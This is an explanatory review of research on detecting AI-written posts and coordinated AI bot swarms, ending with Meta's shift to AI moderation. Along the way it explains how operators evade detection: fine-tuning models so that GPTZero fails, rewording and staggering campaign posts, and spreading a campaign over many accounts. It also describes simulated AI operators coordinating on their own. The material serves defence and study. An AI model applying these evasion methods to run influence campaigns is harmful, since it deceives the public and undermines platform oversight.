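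Style explains much of the difference. Tweets by ordinary GPT-4o were longer than people's, almost always had more emojis and rarely mentioned another user. Most of these differences nearly disappeared in the fine-tuned version's tweets. Detectors that looked excellent had apparently been recognising a chatbot's default style.

Even the 71.6% is a best case, because a platform would need thousands of labelled tweets from the operator's private model to train such a classifier. Dawkins and colleagues found that, for one small fine-tuned model, a classifier trained on the model's own tweets reached 86.4%, compared with 78.2% when the training tweets came from a version that differed only in being trained on more examples. Classifiers trained on tweets from models without fine-tuning reached at most 56% on any fine-tuned model.

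Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, got better results by making the training data more realistic. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. A language model wrote a short profile of each user based on older messages. Another model then read a conversation the user had taken part in and wrote the user's likely reply, at about the same length as the real one. Some versions also included five similar conversations from the user's past. This produced 263,594 pairs of a real message and an AI imitation.

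The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 on messages from users who were not in its training data. The statistical tests reached only 0.65 to 0.68. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters to 0.99 for those above 150. Imitations by the larger of two generating models were slightly harder to detect, as were those based on past conversations. The classifier did well in 16 of the languages, but its AUC in Chinese was only 0.73.

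When Trokhymovych and colleagues tried their classifiers on individual tweets from the fox8 network, the AUC dropped to about 0.72, which was still the best result of any detector they tested. The tweets date from 2023 and came from operators careless enough to get caught, so newer bots may well be harder to detect.

Some of this loss comes from how researchers build test sets. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) assembled 1,882 Russian documents and found that a document's source alone was usually enough to separate human from machine text perfectly. A classifier can learn such a shortcut, such as the formatting of one website, and then fail on text from elsewhere. Trokhymovych and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing each imitation with a real message from the same conversation.

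The two teams disagree about what a realistic operator would do. Trokhymovych and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they think it takes too many resources to use at scale. Dawkins and colleagues spent at most $26 on each of their fine-tuned models. Both could be right, since training a separate model to imitate each of a thousand people would cost far more than training one to sound like Twitter in general. But the cheaper approach was enough to reduce a commercial detector's accuracy to chance.

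### Who gets wrongly flagged

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as machine-written, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were wrongly flagged by all seven. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the Chinese students' essays.

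The likely cause is that people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable (lower in entropy) and so more like a machine's. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found the opposite. Essays by 450 non-native writers had an average entropy of 3.48, against 3.19 for essays by 450 native pupils. Grammatical mistakes make a text less predictable, and Czech's many word endings give writers more chances to make them. None of the three kinds of detector they tested showed a systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest one wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

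Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied the effect of style by holding the author and the content fixed. They used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English, each in its original form and as revised by a native-speaking editor. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three. On the originals from before 2023, which people had almost certainly written, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Four of the statistical tests flagged nearly every manuscript, which suggests that their standard thresholds do not suit academic prose.

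Editing lowered the false positive rate of one trained classifier from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical test, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Improving a person's English may therefore make their writing look more human to one detector and less human to another. The study is evidence that detectors respond to style, but it had no native authors for comparison, so it can't show how much worse detectors perform on non-native writers' text.

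Bias depends on the detector and the language, and developers can reduce it. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites later work in which carefully developed detectors did not necessarily disadvantage non-native writers of English. Kirichenko cites Jabarian and Imas's 2025 audit of four detectors, in which freely available detectors flagged up to 78% of human texts as AI-written. When the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, one commercial detector could still recognise AI text.

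This evidence comes mostly from essays and academic papers, and bias may be worse in short posts. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Nearly all social media posts are shorter than that. A platform would also have to test its detector on different dialects. *BAID* (2025), a set of tests for bias in detectors, includes African American English and Singaporean English as well as essays by language learners.

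### A ceiling for single posts

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that even the best possible detector has a limit, though these failures might only show that current detectors are bad. The limit depends on how much machine text differs from human text, measured by the total variation distance, or TV. TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the gap between the probability that a person writes it and the probability that the machine does. It is 0 if people and the machine write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

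Imagine that there are only two possible replies to a news story, "Great news!" and "About time." People choose "Great news!" 50% of the time, and a machine chooses it 60% of the time. The two gaps are 0.1 each, so TV is 0.1. The best a detector can do is to flag every "Great news!", which gives a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 50%. The difference between those two rates is again 0.1, and this holds in general:

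recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

Recall also cannot exceed 100%. Together, these two limits put a ceiling on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. The first inequality is even more discouraging for a platform, which needs a low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 11% of the machine's posts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

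The proof is sound for any two sources of text. Whether good language models come that close to human writing is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, using a much simplified vocabulary, and found that TV was lower for larger models. They infer that detection will get harder as models improve.

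The results of Dawkins and colleagues allow a rough check on a newer model. When half the texts are human, an accuracy of 71.6% means that recall was about 43 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. TV must therefore have been at least about 0.43 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets, far above 0.1. GPTZero did no better than guessing on those tweets, but a classifier with the right training data did, so the theoretical limit was not the cause of GPTZero's failure. The ready-made detectors lacked information about the generating model.

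A watermark avoids the problem by raising TV. The provider deliberately makes its model write differently from people, in ways readers do not notice, so the ceiling can be close to 1.

### Why more posts help

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the ceiling on detection but argues that it is too pessimistic in practice, because someone who wants to know whether a Twitter account is a bot can usually collect many of its posts rather than just one.

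In the example with two replies, a person who posted 100 times would write "Great news!" about 50 times, and the machine would write it about 60 times. Chance typically moves either count by about five, so using the count to tell them apart would give an AUC of 0.92. With 400 posts, the expected counts are 200 and 240, chance moves them by about ten, and the AUC is 0.998. The machine's preference is still slight, but the gap between the expected counts grows faster than the chance variation as posts add up.

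Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of posts needed to reach a given AUC grows in proportion to this quantity:

(1/TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUC))

If a better model halves the total variation distance (TV) between single machine-written and human-written posts, a detector needs four times as many posts to tell them apart. Some number of posts will be enough unless TV is exactly zero.

This is consistent with the ceiling. Sadasivan and colleagues' formula also applies to collections of posts, but the total variation distance is then measured between collections, and it approaches 1 as they grow. Detection can therefore be nearly perfect for a few hundred posts by the same author even when it is nearly hopeless for one.

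Trokhymovych and colleagues' results on the fox8 network show the effect with real bots. One of their classifiers had an AUC of 0.72 on single tweets. Averaging its scores over 20 tweets from each account raised the AUC to about 0.97, and using all the available tweets raised it to 0.989. If the 20 tweets had provided independent evidence and the scores had followed bell curves, the AUC would have been about 0.995. Posts from one account tend to share a subject and a style, so each new one adds less information than an independent post would. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of their result for such related texts, in which a detector needs more of them than it would if they were independent.

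Averaging also doesn't correct errors that always go in the same direction. The simple version of the theory treats all people as one source of human text, but each person has their own way of writing. If a detector always rates one student's careful English as slightly too likely to be machine-written, averaging over fifty posts will make the wrong verdict look more certain. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment.

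An operator can also spread a campaign over thousands of accounts with a few posts each. Investigators then have to work out which accounts belong together before they can pool the evidence.

### Machine-made text and harmful text

Even a perfect detector would flag honest people who write with AI, such as a nurse who has a chatbot translate her own opinion from Polish. Yang and Menczer had a similar problem when they checked 100 of the accounts that had posted ChatGPT's telltale phrase. They judged that 76 probably belonged to people who had posted or retweeted the chatbot's answers.

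Most falsehoods in the available data came from people. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, ran two trained classifiers over social media posts whose claims fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as machine-written only if one classifier was completely certain and the other did not rule it out. By that standard, 0.93% of the posts were machine-written in 2021 and 1.85% in 2023. The 2021 figure predates ChatGPT, so it probably includes false alarms and posts by older software such as translation programs.

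The share flagged as machine-written was 1.36% among posts rated false and 0.76% among those rated true, though the second figure is only about six posts. In a separate set of news articles about American elections, it was 3.27% for fake articles and 2.61% for real ones. Macko and colleagues see the growth as evidence that propagandists are misusing language models, but acknowledge that their results do not show significantly more use for disinformation than for legitimate purposes. Their method missed up to half the AI texts in some benchmarks, and many more people use AI now than in 2023, so current shares are surely higher. Still, a platform that deleted every flagged post in 2023 would have left the great majority of the false claims online.

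Human-written propaganda passes the test by definition, for instance when a paid commenter types every word.

Dawkins and colleagues recommend starting from a particular harm, such as faked public support, and treating machine authorship as one piece of evidence among several. The strength of that evidence depends on how much ordinary users also write with AI. If an influence operation writes 90% of its posts with AI and ordinary users write 5% of theirs with it, machine-written posts are 18 times as common in the operation as among ordinary users. If ordinary users' share rises to 45%, machine-written posts are only twice as common in the operation, and a more accurate detector would not change that.

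## Can AI spot a coordinated campaign when each post looks ordinary?

A campaign might use 300 accounts that each post twice a week about a coming election, in varied and natural English. No post would break a rule, and no account would have written enough for a text detector to classify its posts reliably. The best evidence that one operator runs them all would probably be what the accounts have in common, such as the links they share or the hours when they are active. Researchers were already searching for such patterns before ChatGPT existed.

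### From shared behaviour to a network

The usual method turns behaviour into a network of accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, use a version that goes back to work by Diogo Pacheco and colleagues in 2021. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as sharing links, using hashtags or posting within the same few minutes, and list which accounts did what.
2. Score every pair of accounts by how much they have in common, giving rare choices more weight than popular ones.
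3. Discard the low scores, so that only unlikely similarities remain.
4. Treat each remaining score as a tie between two accounts, and look for groups of accounts with many ties to one another.

Take an imaginary platform with 10,000 active accounts. A newspaper's election story gets shares from 1,000 of them, and so does a football report. Three articles on an obscure political website (X, Y and Z) get shares from only ten accounts each, as do a gardening page and a chess page. Five of the accounts shared these links:

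| Account | Links shared |
|---|---|
| Ana | Election story, X, Y, Z |
| Ben | X, Y, Z |
| Cleo | Election story, X, Y |
| Dev | Election story, football report, gardening page |
| Eva | Election story, football report, chess page |

A common way to weight a link is log₁₀(all accounts / accounts that shared it). The two popular stories then have a weight of 1 and the obscure pages a weight of 3. The similarity of two accounts is:

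similarity = (sum of the squared weights of the links both shared) / √(S₁ × S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the squared weights of all the links each account shared. The result is 0 for accounts with no links in common and 1 for identical lists. For Ben and Cleo, it is 18 / √(27 × 19) = 0.79.

| Pair | Links in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 3 | 0.98 |
| Ana and Cleo | 3 | 0.82 |
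| Ben and Cleo | 2 | 0.79 |
| Dev and Eva | 2 | 0.18 |
| Cleo and Dev | 1 | 0.07 |

Ben and Cleo have two links in common, and so do Dev and Eva, but Dev and Eva's links are to stories that everybody was sharing. With a threshold of 0.5, only the three ties among Ana, Ben and Cleo remain, and they form a cluster. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of score to measure how much of the same material accounts repost.

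One rare link in common is weak evidence of coordination. If accounts act independently, the chance that a given pair both share article X is one in a million, but 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 50 pairs can be expected to share it by chance. Two rare links in common are much stronger evidence, because the expected number of pairs that share both X and Y by chance is far below one. The calculation rules out only coincidence, because Ana, Ben and Cleo may all subscribe to the website's newsletter, which could lead them to the same links without any coordination.

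Busy accounts need a further correction, because they have more chances to match. Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matching posts, c, by a measure of how much the two accounts publish, where n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of posts:

tie = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

When Antonakaki and Ioannidis first used raw counts of matching posts, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaigns the researchers were looking for, because outlets that cover the same events publish similar posts. Dividing the number of matches by the number of posts per channel adjusts for this. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches get a score of 0.05, while two campaign channels with 40 posts each and 10 matches get 0.25.

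### What language models change

The method used to work well because convincing deception takes labour. In 2022, *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* reported remarkably similar patterns in campaigns to fake grassroots support (astroturfing) on several continents. It explained that the people running the fake accounts do not care about the cause as real activists do, so many put little effort into giving each account its own personality or habits. Their employers rarely have the resources to make them try harder.

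A language model can produce 300 distinct personalities at almost no cost. Schroeder and colleagues' full definition of an AI swarm includes this variety in tone and content, along with the ability to work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older detection methods look for suspiciously similar accounts, and a swarm can avoid the most obvious similarities.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much this weakens detection. They collected 1.07 million messages, mostly in English and Russian, from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran from March to August 2025. They then added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to this real data. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story. They generated 20 kinds of campaign three times each and tested how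 well five detectors could separate the invented channels from the real ones. The table gives the results as AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Campaigns that suit it | Campaigns that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 (synchronised) | 0.42–0.54 (staggered) |
| The same web link | Perfect (shared link) | Uninformative (no link) |
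| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague rumours) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, vague rumours) |

The last detector is a small AI model that converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. The detector found campaigns that used both languages as easily as campaigns that used only one. An operator can easily reword posts, but they still have to convey the campaign's message, which is harder to vary.

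The detector would be nearly useless to an analyst looking for quiet campaigns, despite its scores of 0.87 and 0.94 on them. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten planted channels also flagged 16.6% of the roughly 195 real ones, which is about 32 false alarms for eight correct flags. The ratio would be worse on a whole platform, where campaigns would be far rarer than in this test.

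AI agents may also be detectable because they support one another. Orlando and colleagues simulated a small social network in which ten AI operators promoted a political candidate to 40 simulated ordinary users, half of whom already leaned towards the operators' side. No human told the operators how to coordinate. When they knew only their goal, 82% of their reposts were of other operators' posts. When they also knew who their teammates were, the share rose to 96%, and adding regular strategy meetings did not raise it further (94%). The operators also chose more similar posts to repost than the ordinary users did, with a similarity of 0.28 to 0.35 compared with 0.11, on a scale like the one in the worked example.

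Real operators may leave such traces too. The agents in the campaigns that The New York Times uncovered in September 2026 interacted with one another, according to a German summary, *KI-Agenten betreiben offenbar autonome Netzwerke falscher Social-Accounts* (Wannenmacher, 2026).

### Asking a language model to read the network

Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, made an early attempt to use a language model as the detector. They used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that takes only text, so they had to describe each account in words. One version listed whom the account had retweeted, as "User i is connected to j, k, m". Another stated how central the account was in the retweet network. A third listed the hashtags, websites and usernames in its tweets. In the fourth, the model classified the tweets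 one at a time, and the researchers averaged the results.

They used four sets of accounts, each including some that Twitter or the US Congress had linked to an influence operation. One operation was run by Russian trolls around the 2016 US election, and the three later ones were tied to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, to Ecuador, and to Venezuela. Between 2% and 25% of the accounts in each set belonged to the operation. They trained the model on the earlier half of each campaign and tested it on different accounts from the later half.

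| What the model read | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Hashtags, websites and usernames | 0.91 |
| The tweets themselves | 0.76 |
| Retweet connections | 0.69 |
| Position in the network | 0.69 |
| Older method based on linguistic cues | 0.68 |

Llama 2 needed training to identify tweets from influence campaigns. When Luceri and colleagues asked it, without training, whether a tweet belonged to a campaign, its answers were no better than guesses. It labelled nearly every tweet as part of a campaign when they added a long definition of such campaigns, and almost none when they gave it one example of a campaign tweet and one of an ordinary tweet.

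Giving the model all the information at once also produced worse results than the best single inputs. This is some evidence against the idea that a language model can weigh many weak clues as an investigator does, although Llama 2 is now a very old model. The 0.91 score should be treated with some caution because the training and test accounts came from the same operations. The model may have learned which websites and users a particular campaign favoured, which would be of little use against the next one. The score also varied a lot between campaigns.

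### Adding up weak signals over time

Another approach is to keep using the unreliable text classifier but look for moments when it flags unusually many posts. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in Transformation* that this can reveal a campaign despite the classifier's errors, as long as a large amount of artificial content appears at the same time.

Suppose a classifier flags 60% of machine-written posts and 10% of human ones. In a normal hour, people write 1,000 posts on some topic, and the classifier flags about 100. If an operator adds 100 machine-written posts in one hour, the number of flags rises to about 160. Had people written all 1,100 posts, there would have been about 110 flags, and chance would typically move that number by only about ten. The burst is obvious, even though people wrote five out of eight of the flagged posts. If the operator spread the same 100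 posts over 100 hours, each hour would have less than one extra flag on average, which is too few to notice.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) extends the idea from time to users and topics. A few accounts may produce most of the flags, or flags may cluster around a new topic. To test this, Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages, planted them in real streams of posts and compared several classifiers. RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that developers often train for such tasks, did best. Combining its scores across time, users and topics revealed clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

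Grimme then applied the method to social media data from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. This result is less certain than that of the first experiment, where Grimme knew which messages were artificial, because nobody knows this for the election data. The increase in flagged posts could reflect more campaigns, more ordinary people using chatbots, or a shift in conversation to subjects on which the classifier makes more mistakes.

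### Too consistent to be human?

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) suggests looking for accounts that never step out of character. Olejnik gave four small language models eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic user on the far right, and had them reply to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Half the replies answered the original post, and the other half argued against the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused.

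Another copy of one of the four models graded the replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical score for staying in character was between 4.1 and 4.3. A separate score for ideology varied little between topics. For half the personas, its typical variation was no more than 6% of the average. The persona made much more difference than the model, so defenders could still use a sign that depends on the persona if a campaign switched models.

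The personas showed most clearly in arguments. Depending on the model, 42–64% of the far-left and far-right personas' direct replies counted as extreme, rising to 69–85% when they had an opponent to rebut. Olejnik therefore recommends monitoring whole conversations. Investigators could also question a suspected account, for example by rephrasing the same question over several turns or checking whether its answers about its life story stay consistent.

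This detection method is still only a proposal. Olejnik tested no detector and did not grade real people's comments the same way, so we can't tell whether 6% is unusually steady. Many people with strong political views say much the same thing under every article, so a monitor tuned to consistency might flag a real person who always blames the European Union before it flags a well-designed bot.

### Testing when nobody knows the answer

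All of these methods need to be tested on known campaigns, which are scarce. In 2024, Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* reported that most researchers find bot networks by chance or through outside tips. Telegram publishes no takedown data, and the lists of accounts that other platforms publish are open to doubt. Luceri and colleagues point out that Twitter never disclosed exactly how it identified the accounts in its archive, so a detector that does well on them may only have learned to reproduce Twitter's judgements.

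Researchers have looked for substitutes. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (2017) studied advertisements, because somebody had at least clearly paid to promote them. Occasionally an event seems to offer a natural experiment. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity to support online claims, made in the autumn of 2026, that strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex had silenced bots supporting the German party AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK. Had the claims been true, the accounts that fell silent would have given researchers a list of suspects.

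Researchers can instead create the campaign themselves. Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted invented channels in real data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaign, but the real users could not react to it. To study reactions, they also built a simulated copy, or "digital twin", of part of Telegram. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, played 100 real channels, based on how each had written and behaved from March to May 2025. The simulation replayed real messages from 20 official and state-media channels as its source of news.

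The simulated channels resembled the real ones in some ways. When war broke out between Israel and Iran on 13 June, they began to write more about it without being told to, and over the summer their daily volume on the conflict correlated at 0.86 with that of the real channels. But on the first day their volume only roughly doubled, while the real channels' volume rose more than tenfold. A simple classifier could also tell the simulated posts from real ones, with an AUC of 0.96.

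The detectors failed on the simulated version of Telegram. The best of them, which compares meanings, had identified reworded campaigns perfectly in the real data. In the simulation, its AUC fell to about 0.6, and it had to flag more than half of the ordinary channels to catch 80% of the campaign. One reason was that the campaign channels now published more cover posts. The larger reason was that the same model simulated every channel. By the detector's measure, the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so they all looked like part of a single campaign.

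A simulation can understate how well a detector works if its ordinary users are too alike, but it can also overstate it if the campaign is too uniform. The operators simulated by Orlando and colleagues wrote posts with an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary users. A detector would find those operators easily, but part of the gap comes from the design, since all ten operators backed the same candidate while half the ordinary users opposed that candidate. In practice, a detector would need to tell the operators from sincere supporters of the same candidate, which would be harder.

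Even the campaigns planted in real data may have been too easy to find. Their channels were new and all used text from the same model, while real operations often use older accounts, adapt when platforms catch them and employ people as well as software.

Simulations have become much larger. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) modelled campaigns in ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and ran one with 100,000 simulated civilians and 10,000 AI operators. The main experiments used 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and each simulation was run both with and without the operators. Compared with the runs without operators, the campaigns to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects each moved average opinion by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the campaign to reduce trust in public institutions moved it by 0.34. These results do not predict what would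 happen to real people, because the researchers chose the formula that determined how much each post could change a civilian's mind.

IO Factory has not yet been used to test a detector, and Olejnik and colleagues leave defensive scenarios to future work. Its paired runs, which simulate the same population with and without operators, would be well suited to such tests. Every flag in the run without operators is a false alarm, so researchers could measure a detector's false positive rate there and its recall in the run with operators. They would first need to check that the simulated civilians are as varied as real people, because a single model generates both the civilians and the operators.

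### Constant scanning, practice attacks and AI shields

Schroeder and colleagues make three proposals for detecting swarms, the first of which is constant scanning. Platforms or regulators could require detectors that search live traffic for statistically improbable coordination, and the public could see audits of their performance. The detectors would check whether accounts are authentic and independent, so nobody would have to decide whether a post is true.

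Detection needs to be fast because a swarm of AI accounts can shift opinion and then leave. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated debates among 200 human-like agents and added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority view. In a debate about abortion, when the added agents left after 10 of 50 rounds, the minority view ended only about one percentage point higher than it would have been without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. The size of the effect may mean little, because the simulated people were language models too. But a detector that needs two months of data would be too late for a campaign that lasts two weeks. He, Shen and colleagues add that each signal from an account may look normal even when the combination is part of a coordinated plan.

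Comparing every account with every other also turns up many coincidences. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. Even if the detector flagged only similarities that had a one-in-a-billion chance of arising between independent accounts, each scan would link about 50,000 innocent pairs. A platform would need much stronger evidence, such as larger groups or several kinds of shared behaviour, and would then miss more of the quiet campaigns.

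The second proposal is to test detectors against simulated attacks before real ones occur. Researchers would build a synthetic network with a platform's connections, posting rhythms and recommendation system, release AI agents into it, and use the traces they leave to adjust the detectors. Schroeder and colleagues think this may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave, since defenders cannot see how an opponent's agents make decisions. But the simulated users in the copy of Telegram were nearly identical, and a detector adjusted to such a population could perform badly on real users. Until simulated users become more varied, planting test campaigns in real data is probably safer.

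Third, platforms could offer users optional "AI shields". A shield would label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain briefly why, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. It could score posts on the user's device to protect privacy, and anonymous feedback from many users could serve as an early warning. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm could corrupt this feedback by vouching for its own posts and reporting its opponents'.

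A wrong label does less damage than a wrong ban, and each user can decide how much to trust the labels. But most of the labelled accounts could belong to innocent people, as in the earlier example of a platform with 10 million accounts, and their readers would be wrongly told that the accounts are probably bots. Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, so that its owner can contest a mistake.

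### Grassroots movements also come in bursts

Real people often coordinate their posts. A teachers' union may ask 3,000 members to post the same hashtag at eight in the evening, and many will copy the suggested wording. Their accounts would look at least as suspicious as those in a competent influence operation. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. They expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine activity.

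News has the same effect without any organiser, as the real Telegram channels' tenfold jump on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran showed. Even in calmer months, one in ten of their forwards went out within about two and a half minutes of the original message. A detector that treats speed as evidence of coordination would have flagged the most activity when people had the most reason to talk.

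*Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments written between April 2025 and March 2026 on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine European public broadcasters' news services. It found hate speech from bots, political campaigns and commercial spam, and more coordinated inauthentic activity about Iran than about any other topic. The finding about Iran is complicated by the June war, which fell within that period and presumably led many real people to comment in sudden waves as well.

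False alarms may also fall unevenly on political groups. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the hardest campaign, it wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compares words had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged were those that relay the same sources, such as news aggregators and outlets that echo a government. A platform that acted on such flags without review would silence some communities much more than others. Platforms have suspended real activists by mistake, including an account of the No Kings protest movement.

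Some activity is hard to classify as either coordinated or independent. In what researchers call "cyborg propaganda", real people post AI-written messages from a central organiser. The accounts are authentic and the users may believe every word, yet the campaign is as centrally planned as a bot network. Personal AI tools can also make independent activity look coordinated. They help people with little time or a poor command of a language take part in a debate, but if thousands of them use the same assistant, their letters to a minister may resemble one another even though nobody organised them.

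A successful campaign makes the problem worse by winning over real people. In the simulated Telegram, 15 ordinary channels began repeating the planted story in their own words when the campaign's posts appeared in ordinary channels' feeds. The best detector then wrongly flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels, 11 of which had picked up the story this way. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's history, its position in the network over time and which way influence flows. An account that posted about fishing for three years before adopting the story probably belongs to someone the campaign persuaded, unless the operator bought the account.

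## What happened when Meta moved moderation to AI?

In most of the systems described so far, AI picks out suspicious activity and a person decides what to do. In 2026 Meta began to let AI make that decision too, on Facebook and Instagram. This is the largest documented trial of AI moderation, but it is not a controlled experiment, because Meta changed its models and cut its staff in the same year. Meta has also published only a handful of results.

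### How 97% and 5% can both be true

Facebook used to report that about 95% of the hate speech it removed was found by AI before any user complained. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents in which staff estimated that the company acted on only about 3 to 5% of the hate speech on Facebook.

Both figures can be true because the first, like Zuckerberg's 99% for terrorist content, is a share of removals. Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break the rules on hate speech. Facebook removes 5,000 of them. AI found 4,850 of those first, and users reported the other 150. Then:

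proactive rate = removed posts that AI found first / all removed posts = 4,850 / 5,000 = 97%

recall = 5,000 / 100,000 = 5%

The proactive rate can even improve while the site gets worse. The table compares this example with two others, each with 100,000 violating posts.

| Situation | AI finds first | Removed after a user's report | Left up | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4,850 | 150 | 95,000 | 97% | 5% |
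| Users stop reporting | 4,850 | 0 | 95,150 | 100% | 4.85% |
| Much better AI and active users | 45,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 75% | 60% |

The third site removes twelve times as much hate speech as the first and has the lowest proactive rate.

Wrongful removals can raise the proactive rate too. If the AI in the original example also deleted 5,000 harmless jokes, it would have found 9,850 of 10,000 removed posts first, and the rate would rise to 98.5%.

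Facebook responded to the 2021 disclosures by saying that prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, matters more than the share of those posts it removes. That is reasonable, since a hateful post that nobody sees does little harm. But prevalence doesn't count people whose harmless posts are removed, and they have made most of the complaints about Meta's moderation since then.

### The March 2026 announcement

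In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It had used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, while firms such as Accenture supplied people to review posts. The new tools run on large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

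Meta published results from early tests on four kinds of violation.

| Target | Reported result | What Meta did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that steal log-in details | Found 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts it missed, and how many harmless messages it stopped |
| Accounts posing as celebrities | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | How far the number of fake accounts fell |
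| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as many violations as review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower | What the rate of mistakes is a share of |
| Advertisements with scams or other serious violations | Views fell by 7% | How many honest advertisers it blocked |

Meta didn't give the denominator for the third result, and how many fewer posts were wrongly removed depends heavily on it. Suppose review teams correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 100, so 9.1% of their removals were mistakes. If the AI correctly removed 2,000 posts and its share of mistaken removals was 60% lower, at 3.6%, it would wrongly remove about 75 posts. The number of wrongful removals would fall by about a quarter rather than 60%. If Meta instead meant the share of harmless posts that were wrongly removed, and the AI and the review teams reviewed the same posts, the number would fall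 by the full 60%.

Meta also described a case in which the AI stopped an account takeover. Someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and then changed the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone. The case supports the argument that AI does better with more context, as in the network methods above. However, Meta did not report how often legitimate users produce the same pattern, for example when travelling with a new phone.

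None of the published tests covers hate speech, political argument or coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Scams and sexual solicitation are probably easier to judge than political content, because the violation depends less on who is speaking and whether they mean it. The test on celebrity impersonation comes closest to the problem of influence operations, but Meta can look up the celebrity being imitated, and there is no such person to look up when an operation invents a voter.

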